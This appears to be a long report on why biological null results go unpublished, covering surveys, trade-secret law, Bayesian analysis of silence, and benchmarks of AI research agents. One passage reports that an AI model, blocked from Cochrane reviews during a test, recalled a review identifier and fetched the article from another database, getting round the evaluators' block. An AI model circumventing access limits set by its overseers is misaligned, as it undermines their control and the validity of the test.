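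*Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, a chapter of Springer Nature's survey report, covers 1,489 researchers who had null results and thought it important to share them, but had never tried. Only 4 per cent doubted that null results were useful to other researchers. Their main concern was that journals would be unlikely to accept the work (69 per cent), and 52 per cent did not know where to send it. More than a third had not realised that a journal would publish null results, and 13 per cent worried about damage to their careers.

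The 58 per cent acceptance rate among people who did submit suggests that some of this pessimism is misplaced. But those people had presumably picked their strongest null results, and the question was about the final outcome, possibly after many attempts. A medical researcher in Denmark described submitting a paper to a dozen journals over two years. To get it accepted, the researchers had to recast a complete null as something "slightly less negative", so a reader might not recognise the failure.

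Journal policies give authors little encouragement to publish negative results, according to a US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke review of 215 neuroscience journals, summarised by Curry and colleagues.

| Policy on null studies | Journals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not explicitly welcome them | 180 | 84% |
| Appeared to accept them without extra conditions | 14 | 7% |
| Remainder, presumably accepting them with conditions | 21 | 10% |

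One such condition is that null studies must meet a higher standard of evidence than positive ones. The review covered stated policies, and a journal that doesn't mention null studies may still publish a good one. But an author deciding whether to spend three months on a manuscript has only the policy to go by.

Fessenden (2026), in *Reframing “disappointing” data at Life Science Alliance*, describes a set of assumptions that reinforce each other. Journals assume that readers don't want null results, authors assume that journals don't, and few papers are submitted that might prove either of them wrong. Fessenden edits a journal that invites null results. An earlier one, the *Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine*, closed in 2017, and accounts differ on whether it had succeeded. Schweinfurth and Frommen report that the people running it felt it had, because leading journals now accepted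 negative findings. *Ten Points* says it failed to establish itself and never received an impact factor, the citation score by which many committees judge a journal. The neurology institute's figures cast doubt on the claim that it had succeeded.

### Negative know-how

Companies also keep quiet because knowing about a failure can be worth money. If one firm has spent two years finding out that a way of purifying a protein doesn't work, a competitor who knows this can save the two years. Lawyers call such information negative know-how.

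US trade secret law can protect negative results. The *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985) is a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for the states to adopt. It defines a trade secret as information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret and that has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. According to the official comment, this includes information with "commercial value from a negative viewpoint", such as lengthy and expensive research proving that a certain process will not work.

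Under the comment, publication can end the protection, so a company that reports a dead end in a journal may give up a secret it could have defended in court. The comment also allows several firms to hold the same secret if each discovered it independently, so three companies may each have paid for the same failure and be hiding it from the other two. Competitors may lawfully take apart a product they have bought to learn how it was made, but they can't learn about an abandoned process this way because it leaves no product to buy.

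Courts limit trade secret protection for knowledge of what failed. Daily Journal's *Protecting what not to do as a negative trade secret* (2022) explains that judges want specific examples. The biotechnology company Genentech was allowed to proceed with its claims against JHL Biotech in 2019, probably because it made detailed allegations about what the defendants had downloaded. A software company that claimed to own knowledge of "what does and does not work" in its field lost because the category was too vague. The article also questions whether a court could make Thomas Edison's assistant repeat 10,000 failures at a new job. The demand for detail is a problem for anyone who wants failures shared, because a well-documented list of failed conditions is both the most useful record and the easiest to protect as a trade secret.

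This evidence doesn't show how much biology stays secret for legal reasons. Company employees in the Dutch survey thought most of their animal research went unpublished, but a company that isn't trying to build an academic reputation might publish little even without legal restrictions. Universities have some restrictions too. Among the Springer Nature respondents who had never tried to share their null results, 9 per cent said their institution or funder did not permit it.

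### How failures travel without a paper

Researchers often talk about failures they don't publish. Of the researchers with null results in the Springer Nature survey, 32 per cent had told individual colleagues in their field and 30 per cent had presented the results at a conference, about as many as had submitted a manuscript. Only the people present benefit from a conversation, though a conference abstract may remain online.

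Within a laboratory, knowledge of failures usually passes through supervision. The supervisor who decides that a null result isn't worth writing up can also warn the next student off the same idea. Mont'Alverne, Bradford and colleagues (2024), in *Behind the scenes with genomics researchers*, interviewed eight people on a Canadian project that uses wetlands to clean water from oil extraction. One said that the team had talked a lot about adding microbes to the plants, and that there were published examples where people "claim that augmentation works". The word "claim" implies a doubt that a newcomer would pick up in a meeting but might never find in the papers. The interviewees also wanted more negative results and methodological obstacles published.

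Staff take their knowledge of failures with them when they change jobs. According to IPWatchdog (2017), this is the most common way companies lose control of negative information, ahead of stolen records. A new employee may reveal that an idea failed just by wincing when a colleague suggests it. Courts have trouble separating such knowledge from personal skill, which the law does not protect. Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025) describes a 2002 Connecticut case in which a court stopped an Avery Dennison employee from joining a competitor, partly because he knew about "dead ends" in the testing of ideas for pens and other writing implements. Jones Day describes such orders as rare.

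The remaining option is to write and ask, as the Glasgow physicists did when their piece of sapphire performed worse than they expected. This works only if researchers know whom to ask and get an answer. The cancer project measured how often such requests succeed.

### Asking the original authors

The project set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers published between 2010 and 2012. For each experiment, the staff read the paper and its supplements closely and tried to write a complete protocol, but they always needed to ask the original authors for something. They needed only a few clarifications for 17 experiments, but a moderate amount or more for 99. The missing details were mostly mundane, such as a catalogue number, how crowded the cells were at a certain step, or how many cells went into each mouse.

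The authors tended to be either very helpful or no help. Errington and colleagues rated them extremely helpful for 51 experiments (26 per cent) and very helpful for another 28. The authors were no help or never replied for 61 experiments (32 per cent). Some tracked down former colleagues who had moved to other institutions. Others questioned the value of replication and declined, and one request for details was answered with "a standard procedure was used". Authors tended to help less when they were asked more questions, but the correlation was weak (−0.20). One group sent an additional test that it had left out of its paper because the journal limited the number of supplementary figures.

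Even with good answers, an experiment might not work. Journal reviewers approved plans for 87 experiments, and the laboratories started 76. Of these, 51 needed changes to the approved protocol, and the laboratories could make all the changes for only 21. They completed 50 experiments, about a quarter of the original list.

These figures measure missing methods, which are only a stand-in for missing failures. The project asked how successful experiments had worked, and authors might be less forthcoming about failed ones or might have forgotten them. But some authors may have seen a replication team as a threat, and might answer a friend from a conference more fully. Reporting standards have also improved since 2012, so newer papers might leave fewer gaps.

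*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, the project's meta-analysis, found no consistent association between the quality of the original authors' clarifications and whether an effect replicated. One possible explanation is that many of the original effects were weak or absent, so no advice could have made them replicate. Another is that the meta-analysis could include only completed experiments, and teams that got no answers may never have finished theirs.

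## What can a reader conclude from silence?

A researcher who finds no paper about an approach, and gets no reply from anyone who might know, still has to decide whether to try it. Perhaps nobody has tested it, or three laboratories did and gave up. Probability theory can show how much the lack of a paper should change the researcher's mind.

### From 20 per cent to 67 per cent

Suppose laboratories test 100 additives that might help a protein crystallise, and 20 of them help. Suppose laboratories also publish 80 per cent of their successes and 10 per cent of their failures. Readers will find papers on 16 of the 20 successes and 8 of the 80 failures. Of the 24 additives in the literature, 67 per cent work, although only 20 per cent of those tested did.

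Let b be the base rate, s the chance that a success reaches print and f the chance that a failure does. The rule is simplest in odds, which compare successes with failures:

published odds = b / (1 − b) × s / f

The true odds of success here are 1 to 4. Successes are eight times as likely as failures to be published, so the published odds are 8 to 4, or 2 to 1. These odds depend only on the ratio of s to f. If laboratories published half as much of everything, readers would see eight successes and four failures, and the apparent success rate would still be 67 per cent.

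A reader who knew the ratio could work backwards to the base rate. The economists Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, showed how to estimate this ratio by comparing original studies with systematic replications. If researchers ran every study twice and significance did not affect publication, pairs in which only the first result was significant should be as common as pairs in which only the second was. If a set of replications contains 40 pairs in which only the original was significant and 5 in which only the replication was, significant originals were eight times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones. This simple version assumes that the two studies have the same design and size, and that nobody chose which replications to include based on their results.

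Andrews and Kasy used replication projects in experimental economics and psychology to estimate that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones. Research on minimum wages had no replications, so they used a method related to Egger's test and estimated that results showing a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as non-significant ones. For research on deworming children, their estimate suggested that non-significant results were more likely to be published, but it was too uncertain to rule out no selection at all.

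If the ratio is 3, meaning that successes are three times as likely to be published as failures, a published success rate of 67 per cent corresponds to a base rate of 40 per cent. If it is 30, the base rate is about 6 per cent. None of the estimates of this ratio comes from laboratory biology, so a crystallographer can't simply use one.

### When there is no paper at all

Now take an additive that appears in no paper, and let t be the chance that somebody has tried it. If the additive works, the chance of a paper is st, so the chance of silence is 1 − st. If it doesn't work, the chance of silence is 1 − ft. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

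P(works | no paper) = b(1 − st) / [b(1 − st) + (1 − b)(1 − ft)]

If laboratories have tried only 10 per cent of such additives, this is

(0.2 × 0.92) / (0.2 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 0.184 / 0.976 ≈ 19 per cent

If they have tried 90 per cent, it is

(0.2 × 0.28) / (0.2 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.91) = 0.056 / 0.784 ≈ 7 per cent

To illustrate the second result, suppose 200 of 1,000 additives work. Laboratories try 180 of the 200 and publish 144 successes, which leaves 56 working additives with no paper. They try 720 of the other 800 and publish 72 failures, which leaves 728 useless additives with no paper. So 56 of the 784 unreported additives work.

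| Share of such additives that laboratories have tried | Chance that an unreported one works | Likelihood ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 7% | 3.3 |
| 100% | 5% | 4.5 |

Silence about an obscure compound is therefore almost no evidence that it doesn't work. Silence about glycerol, which most protein laboratories keep on the shelf, would be some evidence, because somebody would almost surely have tried it. Even then, with these numbers, an additive that no paper mentions has about a 1 in 20 chance of working.

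Silence is also weak evidence of failure when most successes go unpublished. Suppose the laboratories belong to secretive companies that publish only 30 per cent of their successes. Even if they had tried 90 per cent of additives, silence about one would lower the chance that it works only from 20 to 17 per cent.

The formula leaves out technical failures. If half the attempts on working additives fail for technical reasons, and laboratories publish these failures as rarely as any others, the 7 per cent becomes 14 per cent. The formula also holds only if laboratories choose additives at random. If specialists have good hunches, they might have tried 30 per cent of the additives that work and only 5 per cent of those that don't. That is still 10 per cent of all additives, but silence now lowers the chance that an additive works to 16 per cent instead of 19.

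Silence after several attempts is much stronger evidence that an additive does not work. If three laboratories each tried it, decided independently whether to publish, and published nothing, the chance that it works falls to about 0.3 per cent. However, it is hard for a reader to find out that the laboratories tried it.

### Untried, or tried and failed?

Suppose a field has 1,000 candidate additives and 24 papers, each about a different additive. Sixteen report successes and eight report failures. Very different histories could have produced the same papers:

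| | Few tried | Many tried, few work | Many tried, few published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additives tried | 100 | 900 | 800 |
| Additives that worked when tried | 20 | 20 | 160 |
| Successes published | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Failures published | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Additives with no paper | 976 | 976 | 976 |
| Unreported additives that somebody tried | 76 | 876 | 776 |
| Unreported additives that would work | 184 | about 6 | 184 |

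The last row assumes that untried additives work as often as tried ones. If few additives have been tried, nearly one in five of the unreported ones would work, and it would be worth a laboratory's time to test some, but if many have been tried and few work, fewer than one in a hundred would. A reader of all 24 papers could not tell which situation applies.

Replications might in principle help a reader tell some of these histories apart. Successes are 8 times as likely as failures to reach print in the "few tried" history and 88 times as likely in the "many tried, few work" history, and the method Andrews and Kasy describe could detect a difference that large. But the ratio is also 8 in the "many tried, few published" history, where laboratories publish 10 per cent of successes and 1.25 per cent of failures. Andrews and Kasy note that publication probabilities can be estimated from published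 results only "up to scale". Multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves the mix of published results unchanged, so the mix can't show whether 76 or 776 of the unreported additives have already been tried.

*The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports that scientists publish links between only a small percentage of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases. It suggests that other links may be missing because scientists lacked the resources or interest to study them, or because they tested the combinations and got negative results. A reader can't tell from the published links alone how much each reason contributed.

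A list of attempted experiments, kept outside the literature, would help readers interpret silence. Andrews and Kasy distinguish a truncated sample, in which readers don't know that the unpublished studies exist, from a censored one, in which a registry shows that a study exists but not what it found. The archive of approved animal experiments in Utrecht turned a truncated sample into something close to a censored one. If a similar list showed that a laboratory had tried an additive and never published, t would be 1 and the chance that the additive works would be about 5 per cent. The list would have to show which experiments were carried out, not just which were approved.

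Like any other reader, an AI agent that has read every paper in the field still has to estimate t from other evidence, such as how obvious the idea is, how much the test costs and how many laboratories have the equipment. Signs such as an abandoned project may also help. The agent should report its estimate of t along with its conclusion, because the difference between 19 and 7 per cent in the example comes entirely from that estimate.

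Unpublished studies also make positive papers hard to interpret. *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015) argues that nobody can say how much weight a finding or a replication deserves without knowing how many studies researchers ran but did not publish.

### Chauhan's null result gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to measure how far this distorts the work of "AI scientist" systems, which propose hypotheses, run experiments or simulations, and write up and evaluate the results. The paper defines a "null result gap" as

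share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share of published hypotheses that are true or replicate

For psychology, Chauhan uses 92 per cent for the first share and 36 per cent for the second, a gap of 56 percentage points. The paper also gives gaps of about 60 points for drug discovery and 35 for cancer biology, and describes all three as order-of-magnitude estimates.

The gap compares two shares of published hypotheses, so despite its name it doesn't measure missing null results. In the crystallisation example, the literature presents 16 of 24 additives as successful, and all 16 work. The gap is therefore zero, even though 72 of the 80 failures are unpublished.

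The gap can also be large when nothing is missing. Suppose laboratories publish all 100 results, but 16 of the 80 useless additives give false positives. Then 36 per cent of the additives appear successful in the literature when only 20 per cent work, a gap of 16 points. Failed replications and missing null results often occur together, but either could produce a large gap, so a reader can't tell from the gap how many failures an AI system has never seen.

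Chauhan's introduction describes a different comparison, between the literature and "the underlying hypothesis space". In the crystallisation example, the difference would be 67 minus 20, or 47 points. It would better measure what readers are missing, but calculating it requires the base rate, which they usually don't know.

The paper next argues that an AI system adds to the bias when it retrieves papers, when it writes about them, and when it evaluates the resulting ideas. Each stage has a multiplier, and the "amplification index" is their product:

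1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

A few lines later, Chauhan multiplies the same three numbers by the psychology gap of 0.56 and gives the index as 1.22, using the same symbol. But 2.18 is the factor by which bias grows, whereas 1.22 would be the size of the gap after it has grown, and a difference between two shares can't be larger than 1. Chauhan says that the index is not a probability and interprets 1.22 as a sign of saturation, in which the system has little pressure left to represent failures, but neither formula supports that interpretation.

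Chauhan acknowledges choosing the multipliers rather than measuring them in a working system. The 1.4 for retrieval rests partly on a social science study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. That selection happens before any AI system starts searching, so including it in the retrieval multiplier risks counting it twice. The 1.4 also rests on more relevant evidence that abstracts often leave out negative findings, which a search can then miss. For writing, Chauhan cites evidence that language models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of the scientific summaries examined. The 1.2 for evaluation is based on language models' preferences for longer answers and for whichever answer comes first, and neither preference obviously favours positive results.

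To show that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers, Chauhan also tries a multiplier of 1.1 for every stage, which gives an index of 1.33. A system designed to look for failures might reduce the bias, but the index could never show this because its definition requires each multiplier to be at least 1.

Applying the three multipliers to the odds of seeing a success instead of a failure would avoid the impossible gap. The odds of 2 to 1 in the crystallisation literature would become about 4.4 to 1, an apparent success rate of 81 per cent. In this example, selective publication has already multiplied the odds by 8, and the AI system multiplies them by another 2.18. Even with Chauhan's numbers, most of the distortion comes from what laboratories and journals publish.

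The paper's general warning doesn't depend on the index. Chauhan imagines an AI system asked to suggest ways to improve self-control. It retrieves years of positive papers on "ego depletion", the idea that self-control runs down with use, and misses a large 2016 replication that found little support for it. This could easily happen, but better retrieval could fix it because the replication is in print, unlike the 72 unpublished failures in the crystallisation example. Researchers can also directly test whether language models overestimate the chance of success, without multiplying assumptions together.

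### Would publishing failures speed up discovery?

Suppose ten laboratories are looking for an additive, all working down the same list at the same speed, and the sixth item works. Together they will run 60 tests if they keep their failures to themselves, but only six if they take turns and announce each failure.

Hearing about failures saves fewer tests when laboratories choose differently. Suppose one additive in a list of ten works, and a different laboratory runs each test, picking at random. Finding it takes 10 tests on average if nobody hears about the failures, and 5.5 if everybody does. Such overlap seems common in some fields. In *No result, no problem?*, Ball (2016) reports quantum physicist Alexander Lvovsky's view that many groups in his field end up working on similar or even identical problems. AI agents built on the same model might overlap even more if they rank the candidates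 in the same way.

Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, studied the question on a much larger scale. They built a network of molecules from biomedical papers published between 1976 and 2010, linking two molecules if they appeared in the same paper. They used five parameters to describe scientists' strategies for choosing experiments, one of which was the preference for well-connected molecules. They considered a strategy more efficient if it needed fewer experiments to uncover a given share of the links.

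Scientists mostly studied molecules close to important, well-known ones and became more conservative over time. This strategy worked well while the network was new but poorly once it had matured. Rzhetsky and colleagues simulated thousands of other strategies on part of the network and concluded that taking more risks and publishing failed experiments would substantially speed up discovery. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), the benefit of publishing failures depends on better rewards for risky research. That makes sense because scientists who make only safe choices have fewer failures to report.

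The model supports the general argument better than it supports any particular figure for the time saved. The science writer Ball points out in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* that working out how a known drug acts can be very useful without adding a link to the network. The network also comes from published papers, so if two molecules are related but nobody has reported it, a simulated scientist who tests that pair will presumably record a failure. Real failures are also often ambiguous.

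McElreath and Smaldino reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this one. In their model, researchers either test a new hypothesis or retest a published one chosen at random. Each hypothesis's score is the number of published positive results minus the number of published negative ones. When true hypotheses and replications are both rare, withholding some negative results about new hypotheses usually makes a high score more trustworthy. This is probably because publishing such a result makes a hypothesis that is probably false available for retesting, and a few of these hypotheses later score well by chance. Withholding failed replications makes scores less trustworthy.

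McElreath and Smaldino's model measures how far readers can trust a score. It leaves out the main benefit of published failures to Rzhetsky's simulated scientists, who use them to avoid repeating experiments. Leaving failures unpublished can also make the literature less trustworthy. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* describes a model in which false claims often become accepted as fact unless scientists publish enough negative results.

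The effect of sharing results also depends on which results people see. For *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024), Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues ran an online game in which groups chose among five projects of unknown value. After the first round, everyone saw the payoffs of the chosen projects and chose again. When the organisers revealed the value of a middling project at the start, groups were 56 per cent less likely to find the best outcome. Players settled for the known project and left others to explore. Revealing the value of a poor project made no significant difference. This fits the theory behind the game, in which ruling out one bad option from a long list changes the search very little. The large savings in Rzhetsky's simulations would have to come from many published failures together.

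Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on the genetics of 3,864 diseases. A later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely for diseases where scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000 than for diseases where all the early candidates had looked poor. Finding a moderately promising gene delayed a breakthrough by 2.8 years on average. To test whether the effect was causal, the team used the fact that scientists tend to study a human gene earlier if mice share it, because the research is cheaper, and the result held. A literature made up mostly of modest successes may therefore keep researchers working on the same few genes for years.

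## Where are failures written down, and can an agent find them?

Scientists state some failures outright in places other than journal articles, including registries, theses, conference abstracts, data files, patents and online discussions. These sources hold different kinds of failure, and some are hard for an agent to search even when they are free to access.

### Registries

Trial registries are probably the most complete public list of attempts in biomedicine. Researchers enter the design of a clinical trial before there are any results. US law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest registry, which is run by the US National Library of Medicine. Results are normally due within a year of collecting the main data, but many sponsors post late or not at all. A null result goes into the same kind of table as a positive one,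 next to the outcome that the sponsor chose in advance, so it is hard to present a null result as a success. If a trial stops early, the entry usually includes a short reason. An agent needs to read this reason carefully, because a trial that stopped for slow recruitment does not show that the drug failed.

ClinicalTrials.gov is free, and programs can search it by drug name. But it covers only studies in people, and most ideas in biology fail long before that stage.

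Animal study registries are much smaller. Van der Naald and colleagues helped launch a Dutch one in April 2018, and Germany has another. Researchers can link entries in the Dutch registry to unpublished data, so they could use it to record a null result or technical failure that no journal would publish. Utrecht University and its medical centre decided to make registration compulsory, but elsewhere it is mostly voluntary. The 272 protocols that Yi and colleagues examined are a tiny fraction of Europe's animal experiments.

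### Theses, conference abstracts and preprints

Theses are a likely place to find technical failures and discarded conditions as well as null results, because doctoral students have to account for several years of work even if most of it failed, and they have far more pages than a journal allows. When Wieschowski and colleagues counted theses, the share of German animal projects with a public result rose from 58 to 67 per cent, so about 14 of the 158 projects had a thesis but no journal article. Examiners read a thesis, but nobody repeats the experiments. Copies are scattered among university libraries, often in the local language and sometimes under embargo. Students also leave things out, which is presumably why Curry and colleagues want universities to make doctoral candidates report all their rigorous studies, in the thesis or elsewhere.

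Conference abstracts are shorter and mostly contain early results, positive or negative. At Utrecht, counting them raised the share of traceable projects from 46 to 60 per cent, or by nine projects out of 67. *How should systematic reviewers handle conference abstracts?* combines 425 reports that followed 307,028 conference presentations, and estimates that only 37 per cent led to a full publication (60 per cent for randomised trials), so for many studies the abstract is all that appears. A few hundred words are seldom enough to distinguish a null result from a technical failure. PubMed, the free index of biomedical papers, omits most conference abstracts. Embase, which the Utrecht team also searched, includes many but requires a subscription.

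An agent should expect smaller gains than these, because both tracking teams could search by investigator, while an agent usually has only a topic. The extra records also weren't all failures, since neither team sorted them by outcome.

Preprints, which scientists post online before peer review, are easier to search. bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, asks authors to label their work as new, confirmatory or contradictory results. Carozza, a biologist working with the preprint advocacy group ASAPbio, found that only 0.48 per cent of 174,208 preprints posted between 2013 and 2022, or roughly 840, had the "Contradictory Results" label. The share was falling. The label suits failed replications best. Authors can choose only one label, so a paper that combines a null result with a new finding will probably go under "new results".

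An agent that filtered by the label would therefore miss many negative results. Khanna's *asapbio organizes negative results preprint competition* lists a winning paper that found no evidence of a direct connection between two regions of the mouse brain. Another winner reports that certain antimicrobial peptides do not directly contribute to ageing in fruit flies, although, according to its title, they lengthen life in another way. Preprints have had no formal review, but they usually include full methods, so a reader can check for obvious flaws. They may also be the only lasting record of a result. Before 2019, about 70 per cent of bioRxiv's "new results" reached a journal, compared with 50 to 60 per cent of its confirmatory and contradictory ones.

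Short-format journals accept single experiments that aren't part of a larger study, so they suit well-controlled null results and failed replications. Many are free to read, and some are peer reviewed. Curry and colleagues recommend these "micropublications", along with data repositories such as Zenodo and Figshare, but report that null findings are still under-represented in these newer outlets. An agent can search the null findings there quickly because there are few of them.

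### Supplements, databases and patents

A paper about a success often reports failures in its supplementary files, such as conditions that did not work or a secondary outcome that did not change. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) calls the main text a "curated and incomplete description" of a study. The supplement comes from the same authors and is about as trustworthy as the paper, though reviewers may read it less closely. The main obstacle is its format, which may be a long PDF or several spreadsheets with unexplained column names.

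Screening databases hold far more failures than any of these sources. PubChem, a free database run by the US National Institutes of Health, includes tests of large collections of compounds against a biological target, and labels each compound active, inactive or inconclusive. Most compounds in a typical screen are inactive. Laboratories often test each one only once, at a single concentration, so an "inactive" compound may simply have failed to dissolve. An agent can look up a compound by its structure, but it won't find the screens that companies keep private.

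Patents contain failures because applicants want to show that their invention is better than the alternatives. A company that patents a tablet coating may include "comparative examples", in which tablets with other coatings broke down too soon. These examples can reveal negative know-how that the company would otherwise keep secret, and most patents are free to read in full. However, applicants choose which failures to include and have a reason to make the alternatives look bad, and patent examiners do not repeat the experiments. US patents may also contain "prophetic" examples, which describe experiments that nobody has carried out. These are conventionally written in the present tense, so an agent that ignores verb tenses could report a failure that never happened.

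### How much is an anonymous post worth?

Researchers also report failures, mostly technical ones, in comments on protocol-sharing sites such as protocols.io and in general forums such as Reddit and ResearchGate. People tend to post when they are stuck, so forums overrepresent failures, unlike journals, and an agent can't estimate how often a method fails by counting complaints. Some sites require a login or block automated readers.

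The likelihood ratio gives a way to compare a post with a registered result. Suppose a laboratory thinks that an additive has an even chance of helping its enzyme to crystallise. It then finds a registered experiment with 80 per cent power that detected no significant effect. Such a result would occur 95 per cent of the time if the additive were useless and 20 per cent of the time if it worked. The likelihood ratio is

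0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75

and the chance that the additive works falls from 50 to 17 per cent.

Now suppose that the laboratory finds only an anonymous post which says that the additive did nothing. If 40 per cent of attempts with a working additive fail for technical reasons, an honest post has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.40, or 2.5. But the writer may have used a different additive, misremembered the result or made it up. Suppose such worthless posts are half as common as honest reports about a useless additive, and equally common whether or not the additive works. The ratio becomes

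(1 + 0.5) / (0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 1.7

and the chance that the additive works falls only to about 38 per cent.

Three independent posts would count for almost as much as the registered experiment, because multiplying their ratios gives about 4.6. But posts in the same thread are rarely independent. The writers may have bought the same bad batch, or one may be repeating another.

A post can still be useful because it often suggests why something failed, which a table in a registry rarely does. If somebody writes that the protein clumps when the additive is cold, the laboratory can check this in an afternoon. An agent should therefore treat the post as a reason to run a quick test and label the post as anonymous in its answer.

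### Why searches miss recorded failures

Many failures are in print but not in the part of the paper that a search covers. *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts may cause bias* (Duyx, Swaen and colleagues, 2019) calls this abstract reporting bias, where authors are less likely to mention a negative finding in the abstract than a positive one, even if they report both in the full text. Major databases such as PubMed search mainly titles, abstracts and keywords, so even a careful reviewer can miss the negative finding.

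They tested the idea on studies of diesel exhaust and bladder cancer. They searched for papers on diesel exhaust and any cancer, read the full texts, and found 28 with a result for bladder cancer. Only 12 mentioned the bladder or an equivalent term in a searchable field, and an ordinary search for bladder cancer found only those 12. The combined estimate from the 12 papers was a 10 per cent increase in risk with exposure, compared with 3 per cent from all 28. Neither estimate was statistically significant, so leaving out the other 16 papers exaggerated a possible risk but did not create a clear false alarm. Those 16 papers were mostly small and contained 19 per cent of the evidence, measured by expected cancer cases.

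Professional indexers base PubMed's subject headings on the full text, but they may use a general heading such as "cancer" for a paper that covers more than three types, so the headings did not solve the problem. A 2001 meta-analysis of the same question missed seven eligible studies, five of which did not mention the bladder in a searchable field. Duyx and colleagues chose this topic because studies of it often report many cancers at once. The share of hidden papers is therefore probably lower for experiments with one main outcome. An agent could find most of the hidden papers by searching full texts, if it can open them.

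Vocabulary is another obstacle. Many search tools convert the query and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then rank documents by how close they are to the query. Chauhan points out that a query based on a hopeful hypothesis is often closer to abstracts that support it than to records of failure, which may use different language. If an agent searches for "glycerol improves crystallisation", a paper entitled "Glycerol does not improve crystallisation" should still rank highly because it shares almost all the words, but a thesis with a table of 40 glycerol solutions, each marked "clear drop", may not appear. The agent would have a better chance of finding the table if it searched for the material and the method without the hoped-for result.

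Some documents are behind paywalls, and some sites block automated readers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes an attempt to check how later papers used retracted ones. The check did not meet the accuracy standard set for it, mainly because publishers' sites blocked the software.

What an agent reads first also affects what it reads next. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small language models that searched for evidence on 200 questions from systematic reviews. Each question had a fixed set of studies, but the order of the search results varied. The researchers scored each study from −1 to 1 according to which side it supported. The average score of the studies the agents read differed by 0.24 depending on whether supporting or opposing studies came first. A statistical correction based on the agent's chance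 of opening each study reduced the difference to 0.15. The correction requires a list of all the candidate studies, so it cannot make up for a failure missing from that list.

### How agents perform in tests

*LABBench2* tests how well AI systems find facts in different kinds of sources. Biologists wrote most of the literature questions so that only one document, or one part of it, contained the answer. The table gives the best scores up to March 2026 on the leaderboard of Edison Scientific, the company behind the benchmark.

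| Where the answer is | Questions | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial records | 120 | 93% |
| Patents | 121 | 91% |
| Research papers | 168 | 85% |
| Scientific databases | 86 | 45% |
| Supplementary files | 125 | 37% |

The two lowest scores are for places that store many failures. Laurent and colleagues suspect that models do poorly on supplements because the files come in so many types. Models also have trouble finding the right item. The best model answered 66 per cent of questions about a scientific figure when given the image, but only 43 per cent when it had to find the paper first. Judging a study was easier. The best model scored 90 per cent when asked why experts had excluded a given study from a systematic review. That skill would help an agent distinguish a sound null result from a badly designed experiment.

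Newer models are probably better at using databases. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) gave agents 25 research questions from biomedical papers published after the models' training data ended. Agents had to download public data, analyse it and match the published finding. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each passed 94.7 per cent of the tasks. This test differs from *LABBench2* and is easier in one important way, because each task named the data source. An agent searching for failures often has to start without knowing which source to try. When a source did not work, the models often failed to look for another way to get the data.

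Agents can sometimes find a document even when researchers try to block it. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on medical questions while blocking access to the Cochrane reviews that already answered them. Cochrane reviews are systematic reviews that many doctors treat as the standard for medical evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recalled the identifier of one blocked review and used it to fetch the article from another database, until the researchers blocked that route too.

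Finding the evidence did not ensure an accurate summary. Jung and colleagues broke each answer into single facts, then combined the share of those facts that the review supported with the share of the review's conclusions that the answer included. The best agent scored 0.337 out of 1. True statements lowered the score if the review did not support them, so this does not mean that two-thirds of the agent's statements were false. Consumer tools such as Google's AI Overview could open the reviews, yet they scored only 0.361 to 0.522 and sometimes contradicted the reviews.

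Two papers can seem to contradict each other because the laboratories worked under different conditions. For example, one may have used older mice. *BioDivergence* (2026) tests whether models can explain why two abstracts disagree when the cause is a difference in context that the abstracts omit. An agent that finds a failure and a success should compare the conditions before deciding that one of them is wrong.

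#### When more reading makes the answer worse

Reading more can make an agent less accurate about failures. *When More Evidence Hurts* (Sun and Guo, 2026) used 140 questions from Cochrane reviews about whether a treatment helps. The reviews had found a benefit for half of the treatments and no effect for the other half. Without search, a Claude Sonnet model correctly identified 42.9 per cent of the treatments with no effect. After reading ten PubMed abstracts per question, it identified 31.4 per cent.

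Sun and Guo also built an agent that reads abstracts in steps and updates its answer after each one. With a limit of three steps it recognised 47.1 per cent of the ineffective treatments, but with 20 steps only 40 per cent. It often had the right answer early and then changed it. When they made the agent stop once its answer had settled, the figure rose to 61.4 per cent. Compared with the 20-step search, the agent got 15 more of the 70 ineffective treatments right and four fewer of the 70 effective ones.

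They explain the decline with a simple model. Suppose a share ½ + b of papers report a benefit even when a treatment does nothing, and the agent believes whatever the majority of papers say. After t papers, the chance that it wrongly reports a benefit is about

Φ(b√t / σ), where σ² = (½ + b)(½ − b)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the average into a probability. If 60 per cent of papers are positive, b is 0.1 and the chance of a wrong answer after 20 papers is about 82 per cent. It approaches certainty as the agent reads more.

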